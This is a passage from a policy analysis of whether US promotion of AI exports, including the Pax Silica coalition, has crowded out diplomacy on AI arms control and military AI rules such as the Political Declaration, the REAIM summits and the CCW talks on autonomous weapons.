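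In a country where Commerce has no office, a State Department economic officer would make the introduction, as with other exports. In Washington, Commerce would handle any export licence and, if Salesforce wanted financing, refer it to lenders. The State Department could follow the deal in its new Commercial Diplomacy Enterprise, which Meridian International Center's *Global Business Briefing with the Hon. Caleb Orr* describes as a live record of the deals embassies are pursuing.

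Salesforce can also win large foreign contracts without the designation. In October 2026, a month before it was designated, it announced a 15-year agreement with the British tax authority worth up to £2 billion. Daly (2026) says in *Salesforce Selected by HMRC to Modernise Tax Services for UK Citizens* that the system will include AI-assisted tools and serve more than 39 million people and businesses. The designation came too late to help with that deal, though American diplomats may have helped in some other way.

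### Commerce leads, and the State Department helps

The executive order made the Secretary of State responsible for the AI export strategy, but Commerce has done most of the visible work so far, including writing the rules and choosing the packages. Representative Bill Huizenga said at a hearing on July 14, 2026, that the Foreign Commercial Service, Commerce's overseas trade officers, is also the programme's lead agency around the world (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks*, 2026).

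Commerce also makes agreements with foreign governments. In November it announced one with Qatar that allows exports of American chips worth tens of billions of dollars, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

Caleb Orr, the assistant secretary of state for economic affairs, testified beside Fogel at the July hearing. According to IANS, he talked mainly about critical minerals, the raw materials for chips, batteries and weapons. The State Department had concluded more than 28 minerals agreements, and Secretary Rubio had hosted 55 foreign delegations at a meeting on minerals in February. If economic diplomacy was taking Rubio's time from arms control in early 2026, minerals were probably a bigger reason than the AI menu, which did not exist yet.

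Both departments claim credit for large sums. Orr said the State Department had contributed to more than $515 billion in commercial gains for American companies since January 20, 2025. Commerce reported $428 billion in deals for 2025 alone. Its Advocacy Center helps companies compete for foreign contracts. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026) credits the center with $383 billion in deals from January 20, 2025 to October 2026.

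Adding these figures together could double-count deals that both departments included. The figures also cover all kinds of exports and do not show how many deals depended on the government's help.

Some members of Congress want the State Department to do more. The proposed Full AI Stack Export Promotion Act would put the Secretary of State in charge of fighting foreign barriers to American AI, with regular meetings for companies and a hotline for complaints, according to Legisletter's *H.R. 6996*.

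An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would matter more to arms control. It would have the State Department write one diplomatic strategy covering both American companies' access to foreign markets and American positions on AI governance in international bodies. The passage on governance repeats the Action Plan's words about promoting innovation and countering authoritarian influence. If the amendment became law, diplomats would have to treat international rules for AI partly as a matter of export sales. They could still negotiate limits on AI, but export officials would have a stronger claim to help shape their instructions.

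### What the staff shortages can show

Representative Young Kim, who chaired the July hearing with Huizenga, gave the clearest evidence of a shortage. She said the Foreign Commercial Service has only about 200 personnel and is present at roughly a third of American posts (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *East Asia and the Pacific Subcommittee Chairwoman Kim Delivers Opening Remarks*, 2026). Elsewhere the work often falls on the State Department's economic officers.

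IANS's summary of the hearing says officials warned of staff shortages in both departments. The article itself quotes no such warning and reports only that the hearing exposed concerns about staffing and unclear responsibilities. Fogel stressed that the service's offices cover about 95 percent of the world's economic output.

The service is thinly spread. It has staff in around 80 countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. and Foreign Commercial Service*, so 200 people would come to two or three per country. Its staff now have 33 AI packages to offer on top of all other American exports.

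A shortage of staff to promote exports is not evidence that anyone has stopped working on arms control. In July, Commerce had not yet designated any packages, so selling them cannot have caused the shortages Kim described. Kim also said the State Department planned to retrain economic officers for commercial work, and did not mention moving anyone from arms control.

Staff cuts were another reason the government could be short of people. The State Department had laid off more than 1,300 employees and put 240 foreign service officers on leave, according to a summary of a March 2026 hearing in Govly's *Restoring Mission Focus* (2026). A bill before the U.S. Congress notes that Commerce's 2026 budget request proposed cutting the staff of the unit that includes the Foreign Commercial Service by 39 percent. Such cuts can leave both export promotion and arms control with too few people, even if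 neither takes staff from the other.

Small embassies without a Commerce office, where displacement is most plausible, matter more to arms control than to exporters. If Fogel's 95 percent is right, their host countries buy relatively little, but each has one vote in the United Nations General Assembly, the same as China. Neither chair's opening remarks nor IANS's report includes an example of an officer at these embassies who neglected arms control for a sale.

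Representative Young Kim's Boost American Business Act might reduce the risk. It would create a commercial specialty within the foreign service and train the people who already do commercial work. The bill text from Kim's office describes the specialty as distinct from other foreign service careers and calls for a larger commercial operation at the State Department. Specialists could leave other officers more time for treaties and security. But if Congress didn't fund extra positions, the department would have to take them from elsewhere, possibly from the arms control bureau.

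### Would the deals happen anyway?

While companies were preparing their proposals, Sam Winter-Levy and Teddy Tawil argued in Just Security that the programme might mostly take credit for sales that would have happened without it. They wanted Commerce to apply a test of "additionality", giving federal support only where it changes the result. The first project the government marketed under the programme was an AI data centre in South Korea, a close ally that already buys from American technology companies and so needed little persuading. Salesforce's contract with the British tax authority, though it came before the designation, suggests that Winter-Levy and Tawil's concern was reasonable for friendly markets.

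They also thought the call was too vague to steer companies toward better targets. Commerce named no priority countries, did not define the national interest, and explained its four criteria in fewer than 70 words. This criticism is slightly unfair, because the call does favour markets where American involvement could affect whether a buyer chooses American technology or technology from a country of concern. But Commerce can also designate a package for any other market, and it relies on applicants to explain why their market matters.

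Winter-Levy and Tawil proposed that Commerce publish a list of large, strategically important countries that might otherwise come to depend on Chinese technology. They also proposed that it ask each company what is blocking a sale and how the government could remove the obstacle. They would give more attention to "on-demand" consortia, which form around a particular deal, unless Commerce gave the pre-set consortia clearer direction.

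They thought the US government should, in rare cases, start the process itself. Commerce and the US Trade and Development Agency would write down what a foreign government needed, American companies would make offers, and the foreign government would choose among them. This would let a country that is nervous about depending on Washington keep some control over what it buys.

They admit that a strict additionality test could fill the programme with expensive failures, because a sale that cannot happen without government support may make no commercial sense.

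The administration's closest reply is Fogel's testimony about the 78 applications. The number shows that companies want what Commerce is offering, but a company that had nearly closed a deal would also want free advocacy and a faster licence. Outside the government, the America First Policy Institute supports the programme in *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* and calls for more funding, more incentives and stronger security guarantees. More money would help companies enter difficult markets, but it would also raise the cost of subsidising easy ones.

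Commerce scheduled the on-demand phase to open on November 30, 2026. In this phase, applicants need to supply only the layers their deal requires. That is closer to what Winter-Levy and Tawil wanted, though Commerce had already planned the phase when it published the call in April. The phase's value will depend on whether Commerce asks applicants why they need help.

A more effective export programme could be worse for arms control. Endorsing a sale that a company has almost completed may take an embassy only an afternoon, for a signing ceremony. Winning over a government that is undecided between American and Chinese suppliers could take months of meetings, and perhaps a concession on another subject. American diplomats would also most need the support of these undecided governments for a broad agreement on AI.

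## Pax Silica: the alliance the State Department built around American AI

Pax Silica is a coalition of countries that want to secure the supply chains behind AI and depend less on China. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, leads the coalition, which is not a military alliance and is not based on a treaty. The State Department can offer membership to a government that is undecided about American AI, while Commerce can show it the American AI options available.

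Helberg's staff and the arms control staff answer to different under secretaries, so it isn't obvious how Pax Silica would take negotiators away from arms control. If it harms efforts to negotiate limits, it would more likely do so abroad, by weakening US bargaining power or credibility.

### What members sign and what they get

Helberg and representatives of Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed the founding text on December 12, 2025, according to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). Helberg argues for a coalition because chip designs, the machines that make chips and the ports that ship them may all be in different countries, so no single government can protect the whole chain, the Chinese financial news site Jinrongjie (2026) reports.

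The *Pax Silica Declaration* is about 500 words long. In it, governments encourage joint work on every layer of the AI supply chain, from refining minerals and generating energy to chips, data centres and the most advanced models. They also want to coordinate against dumping (selling abroad at unfairly low prices) and to cooperate in enforcing their rules on sensitive technology. The text does not name China, but the signers fairly clearly have Chinese prices in mind.

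In return, members "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. This doesn't entitle anyone to chips, and the Jerusalem Post (2026), carrying a Reuters report, calls the framework non-binding. It also says members get access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects. Those opportunities were slow to appear. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* noted that nobody had yet announced clear, practical partnerships between governments and companies, and expressed hope for some by the coalition's first anniversary in December 2026.

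A government could therefore join without giving up much, which probably helped the coalition grow.

### The June summit and the AI Opportunity Statement

Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) joined in early 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). A larger group joined around the coalition's second summit, which the State Department held in Washington on June 25 and 26. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports nine new parties, while MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports ten. The European Commission signed for the European Union, one of the new parties (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*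 (2026) also lists Argentina, Costa Rica, India, Kazakhstan and the Philippines as members. By August, 25 parties had signed, according to the technology policy think tank ITIF (2026).

Helberg chaired the summit. Michael Kratsios took part for the White House, and company representatives joined some sessions, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026).

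Thirty-five governments, including some non-members, also signed a second text there, officially titled the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. Reuters calls it the AI Opportunity Statement. Signing it does not make a country a member of Pax Silica, a distinction missing from some press reports.

The statement is mostly about regulation and investment. The signers support policies that "advance technological innovation and promote investment" and want a "pro-growth regulatory environment". They plan to help venture capital cross borders, build data centres together and explore ways to "jointly export our AI stack" to other countries. An ally that signs is therefore offering to help sell the technology as well as buy it.

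The statement is the clearest result so far of the Secretary of State's fourth duty under the 2025 executive order, which was to help partner countries develop "pro innovation" regulation. Eleven months after the order, 35 governments had endorsed the phrase. MLex summarises the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, but the wording is milder. The signers "support" and "aim" but do not promise to repeal anything. The European Union joined Pax Silica that week and kept its AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks they pose.

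The statement could still be awkward for a future administration that wants these governments to require safety tests before companies release powerful models. It might have to ask some of them to revise a position they took at Washington's invitation.

### A fund, a cargo scheme and the San Francisco Declaration

To give members something more tangible, the State Department announced on March 26 that it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and the semiconductor supply chain (Bureaucracy Times, *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). Helberg presented a plan for a voluntary investment consortium that would aim for $4 trillion, with the $250 million as the American government's opening contribution (Tom's Hardware, *Trump administration targets $4 trillion Pax Silica investment fund for semiconductors*). To reach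 that target, other investors would have to supply about $16,000 for every dollar of that contribution.

The department said it would work with Congress to allocate the $250 million, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish from public records how much, if any, Congress had approved or the department had spent.

The fund is one way Pax Silica could compete directly with arms control for money, because foreign assistance pays for both the fund and some of the State Department's nonproliferation programmes. But the reporting on the fund does not connect it to a cut in nonproliferation work.

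On August 12 the department invited applications to build the "Silicon Highway", a system for checking cargo that would begin in Panama and was meant to speed up trade in AI goods. A shipper would attach cryptographic proof of what a shipment contained and where it came from. Software would compare the proof with customs declarations and shipping records to estimate the risk. Low-risk cargo would move through customs faster, but customs officers would still make the legal decision to admit or stop a shipment.

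The department offered up to $50 million and closed applications after eight days. The federal grants listing gave the programme's estimated total funding as $0. Bureaucracy Times points out that the discrepancy does not prove the money was missing, but as of November 17 it had not been able to confirm any awards.

On November 15 Helberg gathered a smaller group at a "Founders Retreat" in San Francisco. The United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with nine partners: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. The State Department said in a press release, summarised in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), that the coalition now has "a common baseline and a path to act on it".

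The baseline is a shared description of what needs protecting. One category is sensitive technology, including software, materials and knowledge as well as finished goods. The other is critical infrastructure, such as ports, power networks and communications systems. The path consists of five proposed working groups, which would cover:

- policy frameworks that favour innovation;
- the use of "super intelligence" (SI) in important industries;
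- supply chain cooperation;
- secure hubs for supply chains;
- SI security and resilience.

### Safety, testing and military use in the texts

Someone hoping for a mutual limit on AI would find little in any of these agreements.

| Text | Closest wording to AI safety | Testing | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | "Trustworthy systems" are essential to security and prosperity | No clause | No clause |
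| AI Opportunity Statement, June 2026 | "Secure and trusted AI ecosystems" | Companies and citizens should be able to test AI systems | No clause |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026, in the State Department's summary | A working group on SI security and resilience | None in the summary | Hostile actors should not gain a military advantage from members' technology |

The words "trusted" and "trustworthy" can mean different things. An AI safety researcher might call a model trustworthy if it does not deceive its users or help them build weapons. In the founding declaration, the word appears among passages about reliable suppliers and protection from hostile control. A model could meet the declaration's standard and still help an authorised user design a pathogen.

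In the June statement, the signers say they want to empower builders to "test, deploy, and scale" AI, but they do not ask builders to pass a test before deploying it.

The San Francisco signers want to prevent thefts and transfers that would give a hostile country a military or intelligence advantage. Their approach works like an export control, and it does not limit how a member's own armed forces use the same technology.

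The omission from the founding declaration is weak evidence of displacement, because nobody expects an economic agreement to set rules for warfare. The June statement is stronger evidence, because in it 35 governments set out a shared approach to AI policy. They could have included a sentence on preventing accidents or misuse but did not, though the text does not show whether anyone proposed one.

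### The August letter

By August the State Department was considering asking the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement for a further commitment. Reuters reported on August 14 that American officials had drafted a letter to tell them that they could not belong to both the American coalition and its Chinese rival (Stanciuc, 2026, *Pax Silica*).

The officials described signing the Pax Silica Declaration as a commitment rather than a membership subscription, and ruled out combining it with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". They did not name China. An official who spoke to Reuters anonymously said more plainly that "you can't have it both ways".

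The alarm was over Kazakhstan, which in June had become the first Central Asian country to join Pax Silica, bringing large reserves of the minerals needed to make advanced chips. It then joined the Chinese organisation, and Reuters knew of no other country in both. The Trump administration had particular reason to care about minerals because China had used its near-monopolies over some of them to retaliate in the tariff war.

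The August reports show that officials drafted the letter, but not that they sent it. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not determine when the department planned to send it or whether officials would change it first. The department declined to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". The reports also contain no reply from any of the 35 governments, and Kazakhstan's embassy in Washington did not respond to Reuters. Kazakhstan was not among the ten countries that signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, but neither were most other members, so its absence does not show its position on the letter.

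The draft is odd in two ways. First, the officials presented exclusivity as something members had agreed to, but the founding declaration has no clause about joining other groups. The nearest passage concerns "reducing excessive dependencies", and a country could reasonably argue that joining two coalitions does that. Second, at least ten of the 35 addressees had signed only the June statement, so officials would have been warning them about the duties of a membership they did not hold.

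It is also unclear how much a country would lose by ignoring the warning. The only penalty threatened in the reported draft was exclusion from Pax Silica, whose fund had no confirmed money and whose main benefit was a chance to invest. Governments may have feared something worse, such as losing access to American chips.

They also had some reason to keep a second supplier. Experts told Axios in June that Washington was undermining its own exports by improvising its decisions about access to advanced models (*China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, 2026). The government suspended access to two American models that same month, and a country that had just watched this happen might think it prudent to join every initiative open to it.

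### The Chinese-led organisation

The rival group is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement creating it in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). A month later it had 38 members. Premier Li Qiang proposed it a year before the signing, several months before Pax Silica existed, so Beijing did not create it in response to Helberg's coalition.

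China describes WAICO as an intergovernmental organisation that upholds the principles of the United Nations Charter. President Xi Jinping calls it China's answer on behalf of the Global South. According to IANS's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026), Xi has promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses, new centres for applying AI, and an AI weather system for 30 countries. Xi also promotes China's open-weight models. To a poor country with few minerals and no chip industry, this may well look better than a share in securing the semiconductor supply chain.

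The offer could become less generous. Reuters reported in August that Beijing was considering restrictions on foreign access to some of China's leading models.

The idea behind WAICO is "digital sovereignty". In a position paper for a United Nations cybersecurity meeting in July, China argued that every country has the right to choose its own path in developing digital technology. This principle is attractive to a government that Washington has just told to pick a side, but it is less promising for arms control, because a binding limit restricts that choice and verification may mean letting foreigners inspect a country's data centres.

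American officials also speak of sovereignty. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios spoke of rejecting global governance to pursue "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). A negotiator who proposed inspections would therefore have met the same objection in both capitals, and in Washington before anyone drafted the August letter.

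### Does choosing sides make shared limits harder?

IANS compares the two groups to the blocs of the Cold War, with chips and AI in place of nuclear arsenals. That precedent is encouraging because it suggests that the leading powers of rival blocs can restrict trade with each other and still negotiate. Western governments kept a common list of technologies that their companies could not freely sell to the Soviet bloc, and they kept it while Washington and Moscow agreed on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and then on the first limits on their own long-range missiles.

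No country had to leave an alliance to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Neutral countries were also useful to the negotiators, who held the first talks on limiting missiles alternately in Helsinki and Vienna. Finland has now joined Pax Silica. Kazakhstan, which gave up the nuclear weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union, would be a plausible go-between on AI because it belongs to both groups. The draft letter was an attempt to end that dual membership.

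The damage would be limited as long as governments had other places to meet. In August, WAICO's members and the 35 signatories of the June statement together made up well under half of the United Nations' 193 members, so most countries had not chosen a side. The draft letter, as Reuters quoted it, would not have stopped a Pax Silica member from discussing AI with China at the United Nations. Problems would start if each group wrote its own safety rules and treated the other's as a rival product.

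Chinese officials and state media say that Pax Silica has harmed American credibility. The Chinese embassy accused Washington of politicising technology. In the Global Times article *US AI take-sides push risks tech split*, Qi and Yin (2026) quoted observers who called the letter a zero-sum manoeuvre. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) described the November signatories as "an exclusive small circle".

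Beijing would probably complain about any American coalition, so these statements are weak evidence of whether it would otherwise have accepted a limit. Its behaviour is better evidence. On November 16, the day after the San Francisco signing, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning criticised closed groups but also urged all parties to work together on AI governance, Jinrongjie reports. The Chinese and American governments also held direct talks on AI that autumn.

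Earlier evidence also weighs against the credibility argument. In February, two months after Pax Silica began, the United States and China both signed the New Delhi Declaration on AI, along with the European Union, Russia and Iran, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. One of its seven themes was "secure and trusted AI". So membership in a rival coalition did not stop the United States from signing the same text as China. However, the declaration was non-binding, which makes signing it a weak test of trust, and it came six months before the letter.

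The bargaining argument has a little more support. Kazakhstan borders China, so an American ambassador who asks it to leave WAICO is asking for a large favour. The ambassador would then be in a poor position to ask for another, such as support for common rules on testing powerful models.

Partner governments may also face opposition at home. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a proposed Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. A government that defends such a project against its own voters may be reluctant to do more for Washington for a while.

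Displacement is still hard to find here, because the accounts of the June summit and the August letter mention no limit that American diplomats wanted to ask for. The February trip to New Delhi fits the common cause explanation better, since exports could hardly crowd out a proposal that the same officials already opposed. The delegation, which included Helberg and a senior Commerce official, promoted American exports, and Kratsios rejected global governance on the same visit.

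### Could the bloc adopt safeguards first?

A supporter of Pax Silica could reply that an aligned bloc is the best place to start. Twenty-five parties that already work together can agree on a rule faster than 193 can. They also control much of what advanced AI needs. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, South Korea makes much of the specialised memory, and American companies design most of the processors.

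Pax Silica's members could agree to require safety tests before anyone uses more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model. They could enforce the rule by refusing to supply chips to any developer that broke it. If the rule also applied to American laboratories, it would be restraint diplomacy, even without China's signature. It might also make a deal with China easier, because the United States could offer Beijing limits on its allies' data centres as well as its own.

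The coalition may end up building some of the equipment needed to verify AI agreements, for commercial reasons. The UAE has proposed a system that would verify where advanced American AI chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised, according to Middle East AI News. The Silicon Highway could add reliable records of shipments. Scher and Thiergart, among others, want to verify AI agreements partly by tracking chips, and such records would help.

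Both systems would mainly reassure the United States about its customers. To verify a mutual limit, Washington would have to give other governments comparable information about American data centres, which is a much bigger step. The UAE has an obvious reason to accept monitoring, since it wants chips that Washington might otherwise refuse to sell. The United States would need its own reason, most likely that China would agree to the same inspections.

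China's absence would also limit which rules the bloc could adopt. Members joined for investment and access to technology, and they would be reluctant to slow their own companies while Chinese ones carried on. They would be more likely to accept rules that put little burden on companies, such as sharing reports of serious accidents or checking whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

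The proposed working group on SI security and resilience could take these up. It would probably begin with preventing the theft of advanced models, which American companies already want and which would keep dangerous models away from criminals. Mandatory testing would be harder to win support for, because the coalition plans another working group to promote regulation that favours innovation, and the two groups would deal with many of the same companies.

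## Rules for military AI: the Political Declaration, the REAIM summits and the Geneva talks

None of the Pax Silica texts limits what a member's own armed forces may do with AI. The State Department once promoted a text that did, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in February 2023 at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). American diplomats then sought other governments' support for it, but they stopped in 2025, the same year the White House told the department to promote AI exports. If export promotion displaced any diplomacy to restrain AI, it most likely displaced this effort.

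### What governments promised in the Political Declaration

The Declaration covers much more than autonomous weapons. It applies to any military AI, including software that analyses intelligence or plans fuel deliveries. Governments that endorse it agree that their armed forces should use AI within "a responsible human chain of command and control" and should minimise accidents and unintended bias, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a commentary from the US military academy at West Point. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) counts ten measures. Among other things, governments should:

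- check that their military AI complies with international law, for example through legal reviews;
- have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, including weapons;
- train the people who operate AI systems, so that they know the limits and don't trust the output blindly;
- give each system a well-defined purpose and test it for that purpose throughout its life;
- be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

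The Declaration is restraint diplomacy because its promises apply to the United States too, but it is mild. It bans no weapon, provides for no inspectors and leaves each government to judge its own conduct. Several of its measures also resemble rules the Pentagon already had in a 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons and in ethical principles it adopted in 2020, during Donald Trump's first term.

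The United States gave up little by making these promises, and it had something to gain because other countries' mistakes can endanger American forces. For example, another country's badly tested air defence system could fire on an American plane and cause a crisis that neither government wanted.

Support for the Political Declaration grew quickly in late 2023. Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsing states on November 1, according to the Lieber Institute. Two weeks later the State Department counted 47 (Vergun, 2023, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*). By March 2024 there were 54, not including China or Russia. That month the department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries at a first plenary meeting. The endorsers planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States.

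The American-led meetings meant to help endorsing governments apply the declaration were probably more useful than the signatures. A defence ministry that has never tested an AI system can learn much more from a ministry that has than from a sentence telling it to test one. The meetings stopped with the change of administration in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*.

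### The UN vote of November 2025

On November 6, 2025, the United States voted against a United Nations resolution on military AI in the General Assembly's First Committee, where all UN members debate disarmament. It had voted for a similar resolution a year earlier. Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted against the 2025 resolution, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). The chair announced 163 votes in favour, while Klare gives 166.

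The resolution, sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea, called only for three days of talks in Geneva in 2026, where governments would exchange views on military AI. The UN estimated the cost at about $77,600 (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting*, 2025). The Dutch delegate said that the sponsors had no fixed endpoint in mind and that countries could move at their own pace.

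The American delegate objected to what the meeting might lead to, saying the Trump administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The administration saw the resolution as a possible first step toward central control of the technology and of American "war fighters". The delegate added that settling the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. Three days of discussion fall far short of central control, but the worry about a first step had some basis. Just Security, which regretted the American position, also thought the meeting might lead to a formal UN working group.

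Russia also voted against the resolution, but for nearly the opposite reason. Its delegate objected to the emphasis on REAIM and complained that the resolution promoted "an exclusively Western approach" built on the idea of responsible use. The United States had done as much as anyone to spread that idea before voting against a resolution based on it.

The American delegate did not mention exports, though the remark about innovation comes closest. Klare connects the vote to Trump's talk of a race for "global dominance" in AI and to technology executives who see even mild international controls as a threat. But those are mainly reasons to develop AI freely at home, and a meeting in Geneva would not have prevented the sale of data centres.

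American votes on subjects unrelated to AI exports point to a broader cause. The same morning, the United States was the only country to vote against a resolution on environmental standards in arms control agreements, which 170 countries supported. In October 2026 it was the only country to vote against a resolution on the illegal trade in small arms. The committee had adopted that resolution without a vote every year from 2022 to 2025, and 178 countries supported it this time, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026).

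On the same day as the AI vote, however, the Trump administration accepted a new permanent UN forum on cybersecurity, though it objected to references to gender and development goals and insisted on low costs. It also won approval for its own text about countries that break arms control agreements. A general dislike of the UN therefore cannot explain why the administration was harder on AI than on cybersecurity, which is also a sensitive technology with obvious military uses. The administration evidently thought AI was too valuable to discuss at the UN, though AI's commercial and military value are hard to separate.

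A second resolution that autumn dealt with AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. The General Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, according to the United Nations. The United States voted against it, as did Britain, France and Russia, and no country with nuclear weapons supported it. The American vote is weaker evidence about the Trump administration, since the United States may have opposed the resolution just because it is a nuclear power.

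### Whether the United States still stands by the Declaration

There is no clear official answer. Governments can abandon a non-binding text without notifying anyone, so the lack of a formal withdrawal would be weak evidence of continued support.

The American statement at the UN in November 2025 is the closest thing to an official position, but it did not mention the Declaration. The delegate called the United States "the gold standard" for military AI, citing the Pentagon's weapons directive and ethical principles, and welcomed discussions with other countries outside the UN. The omission was surprising because the Declaration was such a discussion, led by the United States and based largely on the same Pentagon policies. A government that still valued it had an ideal opportunity to mention it. But the delegate also spent much of the statement listing things the administration rejected,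 and the Declaration was not among them.

The Pentagon may well continue to follow most of the ten measures as its own policy, which would help to prevent accidents. But it can rewrite that policy without telling anyone, and no foreign government could complain of a broken promise, because the policy is not a commitment to other countries.

### The A Coruña summit

The REAIM summits were the other main place to discuss voluntary rules. The United States took an active part in the first two, in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, and about 60 countries endorsed each summit's statement. China did not endorse the Seoul statement, mainly because of a passage about keeping humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons.

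At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, on February 4 and 5, 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document. Neither the United States nor China did. Horowitz and Kahn report that both sent much smaller delegations than they had to Seoul. Russia did not attend.

The smaller American delegation is consistent with staff having been moved from arms control to export promotion. But the Chinese delegation also shrank, which an American export order cannot explain. The State Department had also closed its office for multilateral disarmament seven months earlier, which would have left fewer people to send whether or not other staff moved to export work.

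The American withdrawal probably also affected other governments. Horowitz and Kahn thought countries were reluctant to sign principles that the great powers might oppose. The Spanish summit's document may also have been harder to sign, because it is easier to endorse responsible AI in general than to agree on how to achieve it. The Seoul statement listed 20 actions but gave little detail on how to carry them out, and the organisers of the Spanish summit wanted to fill that gap.

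Horowitz and Kahn want middle powers such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain to carry on regardless, and to take over some of the training and advice that the Political Declaration used to provide. This might preserve much of the practical benefit, but it would do less to reassure people about the American armed forces, which are among the heaviest users of military AI.

### What a treaty mandate would have meant

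The Geneva talks are about a stronger measure, a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. They are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties make decisions by consensus, so any one country can block a decision.

A large majority of countries wants rules for autonomous weapons. The UN General Assembly's First Committee votes each year on a resolution about them, which 161 countries supported in 2024 (*161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*), 156 in 2025 (*156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*) and 163 in 2026 (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*), according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. The full General Assembly passed the 2025 text by 164 votes to 6 (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). These resolutions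 do not create a treaty, and the Assembly can recommend negotiations but cannot make the CCW hold them.

In September 2026 a CCW expert group agreed on a text defining autonomous weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called a first step towards treaty talks. Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) reported that American and Russian opposition had put the agreement in doubt a day earlier. The CCW's review conference, which opened on November 16, then had to decide what the experts should do next.

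| Proposal | What the experts would do | Legal force of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Negotiate a protocol within one year | Binding |
| The conference chair | Negotiate a protocol within two years | Binding |
| Britain, France and Germany | Negotiate an "instrument" | Left open |
| United States | Hold talks for up to five years | Non-binding |
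| The final decision | "Elaborate" an instrument by 2028 | Left open |

The source for most of these positions is *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026), a Reuters report published by The Straits Times. An Irish-led group had worked out the details of a one-year mandate. The experts would have met three times in 2027, for a total of 25 days, and given a draft protocol to the CCW's annual meeting, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article.

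Such a mandate would not have bound the United States to anything. The CCW's members would still have had to adopt the draft by consensus, and each country would then have decided whether to join the protocol. American diplomats could have accepted the mandate in November and rejected the result later. They presumably objected to the pressure that a nearly finished treaty would put on them.

### Is existing law enough?

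The United States officially objected to a treaty on legal grounds. It prefers guidelines because it holds that international law already governs how armies fight. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to call off an attack that would do excessive harm to civilians. Those duties belong to the commander who uses a weapon, however sophisticated it is. By this argument, a commander who can't predict what an autonomous drone will hit is already forbidden to launch it, and a treaty would add nothing.

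Jurist reports that most governments in Geneva replied that the existing rules were not designed for automated targeting decisions. The International Committee of the Red Cross also says that existing law does not sufficiently address the specific risks. A drone might choose its target hours after launch, when a bus has arrived at a crossroads that was empty before. General principles leave room for argument about whether the commander should have foreseen this. A protocol could limit how long such a weapon may search, over how large an area and for which kinds of target.

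The American argument is respectable, and several allies have made versions of it. It does not depend on whether the United States exports AI.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the conference. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text then weakened. Løvold works for an organisation that wants a treaty, but the account is detailed and other reports agree on the outcome.

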